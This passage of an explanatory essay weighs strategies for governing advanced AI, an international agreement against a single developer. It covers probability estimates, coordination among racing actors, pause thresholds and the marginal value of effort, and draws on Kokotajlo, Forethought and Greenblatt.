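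Kokotajlo gives humanity a roughly 25 to 30 percent chance of reaching the future he prefers, according to a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez. That future includes international coordination, hardware checks to enforce agreements, and democratic decisions about what values to give superintelligent AI. His estimate is higher than the 3 to 15 percent that he and four co-authors gave for Plan A in "AI 2040", but the two figures describe different things. Reaching a good future presumably includes surviving, so an analyst who used his figure as *q* and then multiplied it by a separate chance of avoiding catastrophe would probably count some of the danger twice.

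Stopping the race is difficult partly because so many participants would have to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that it would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If eight of them had to agree, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all would agree would be only 43 percent. Their decisions are not independent, however, because each would be more willing to sign if the others did, especially if it is racing only because it expects them to continue.

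Each participant also has its own break-even point, which may be far from that of the world as a whole. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leading and trailing states switch from racing to pausing at different thresholds, which depend on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be. Both will choose to pause only if both thresholds are met, even if a pause would clearly benefit everyone else. Better evidence of danger could therefore make a common rule more feasible as well as more valuable.

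Getting a single developer may well take deliberate action, which could fail. Forethought disputes the argument that centralisation is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one project. It replies that if revenues are more than double the cost of training, a second project can enter, split the revenue and still cover its costs. Competition law also works against monopolies, and governments can be closely involved through contracts without merging the companies.

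An estimate should account for how good each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Forethought argues tentatively against centralisation, but says it could be wrong if a very good version of a central project became achievable, or if the achievable versions of a world with several projects were bad. The estimate should therefore use the version of each world that an attempt would probably produce, which may be much worse than the one its supporters describe.

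The value of an extra hour of work or unit of money is the amount it raises the chance of success, multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure. The option where this is largest is not always the one with the highest value of trying. In the table, one extra percentage point is worth about 0.0015 for the common rule and 0.0012 for the single developer. If the same effort could add two points to the chance of a single developer but only one to the chance of a common rule, it would do more good on the single developer.

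Greenblatt's plans raise the same issue. Although Plan A carries the lowest risk, he suggests people mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.
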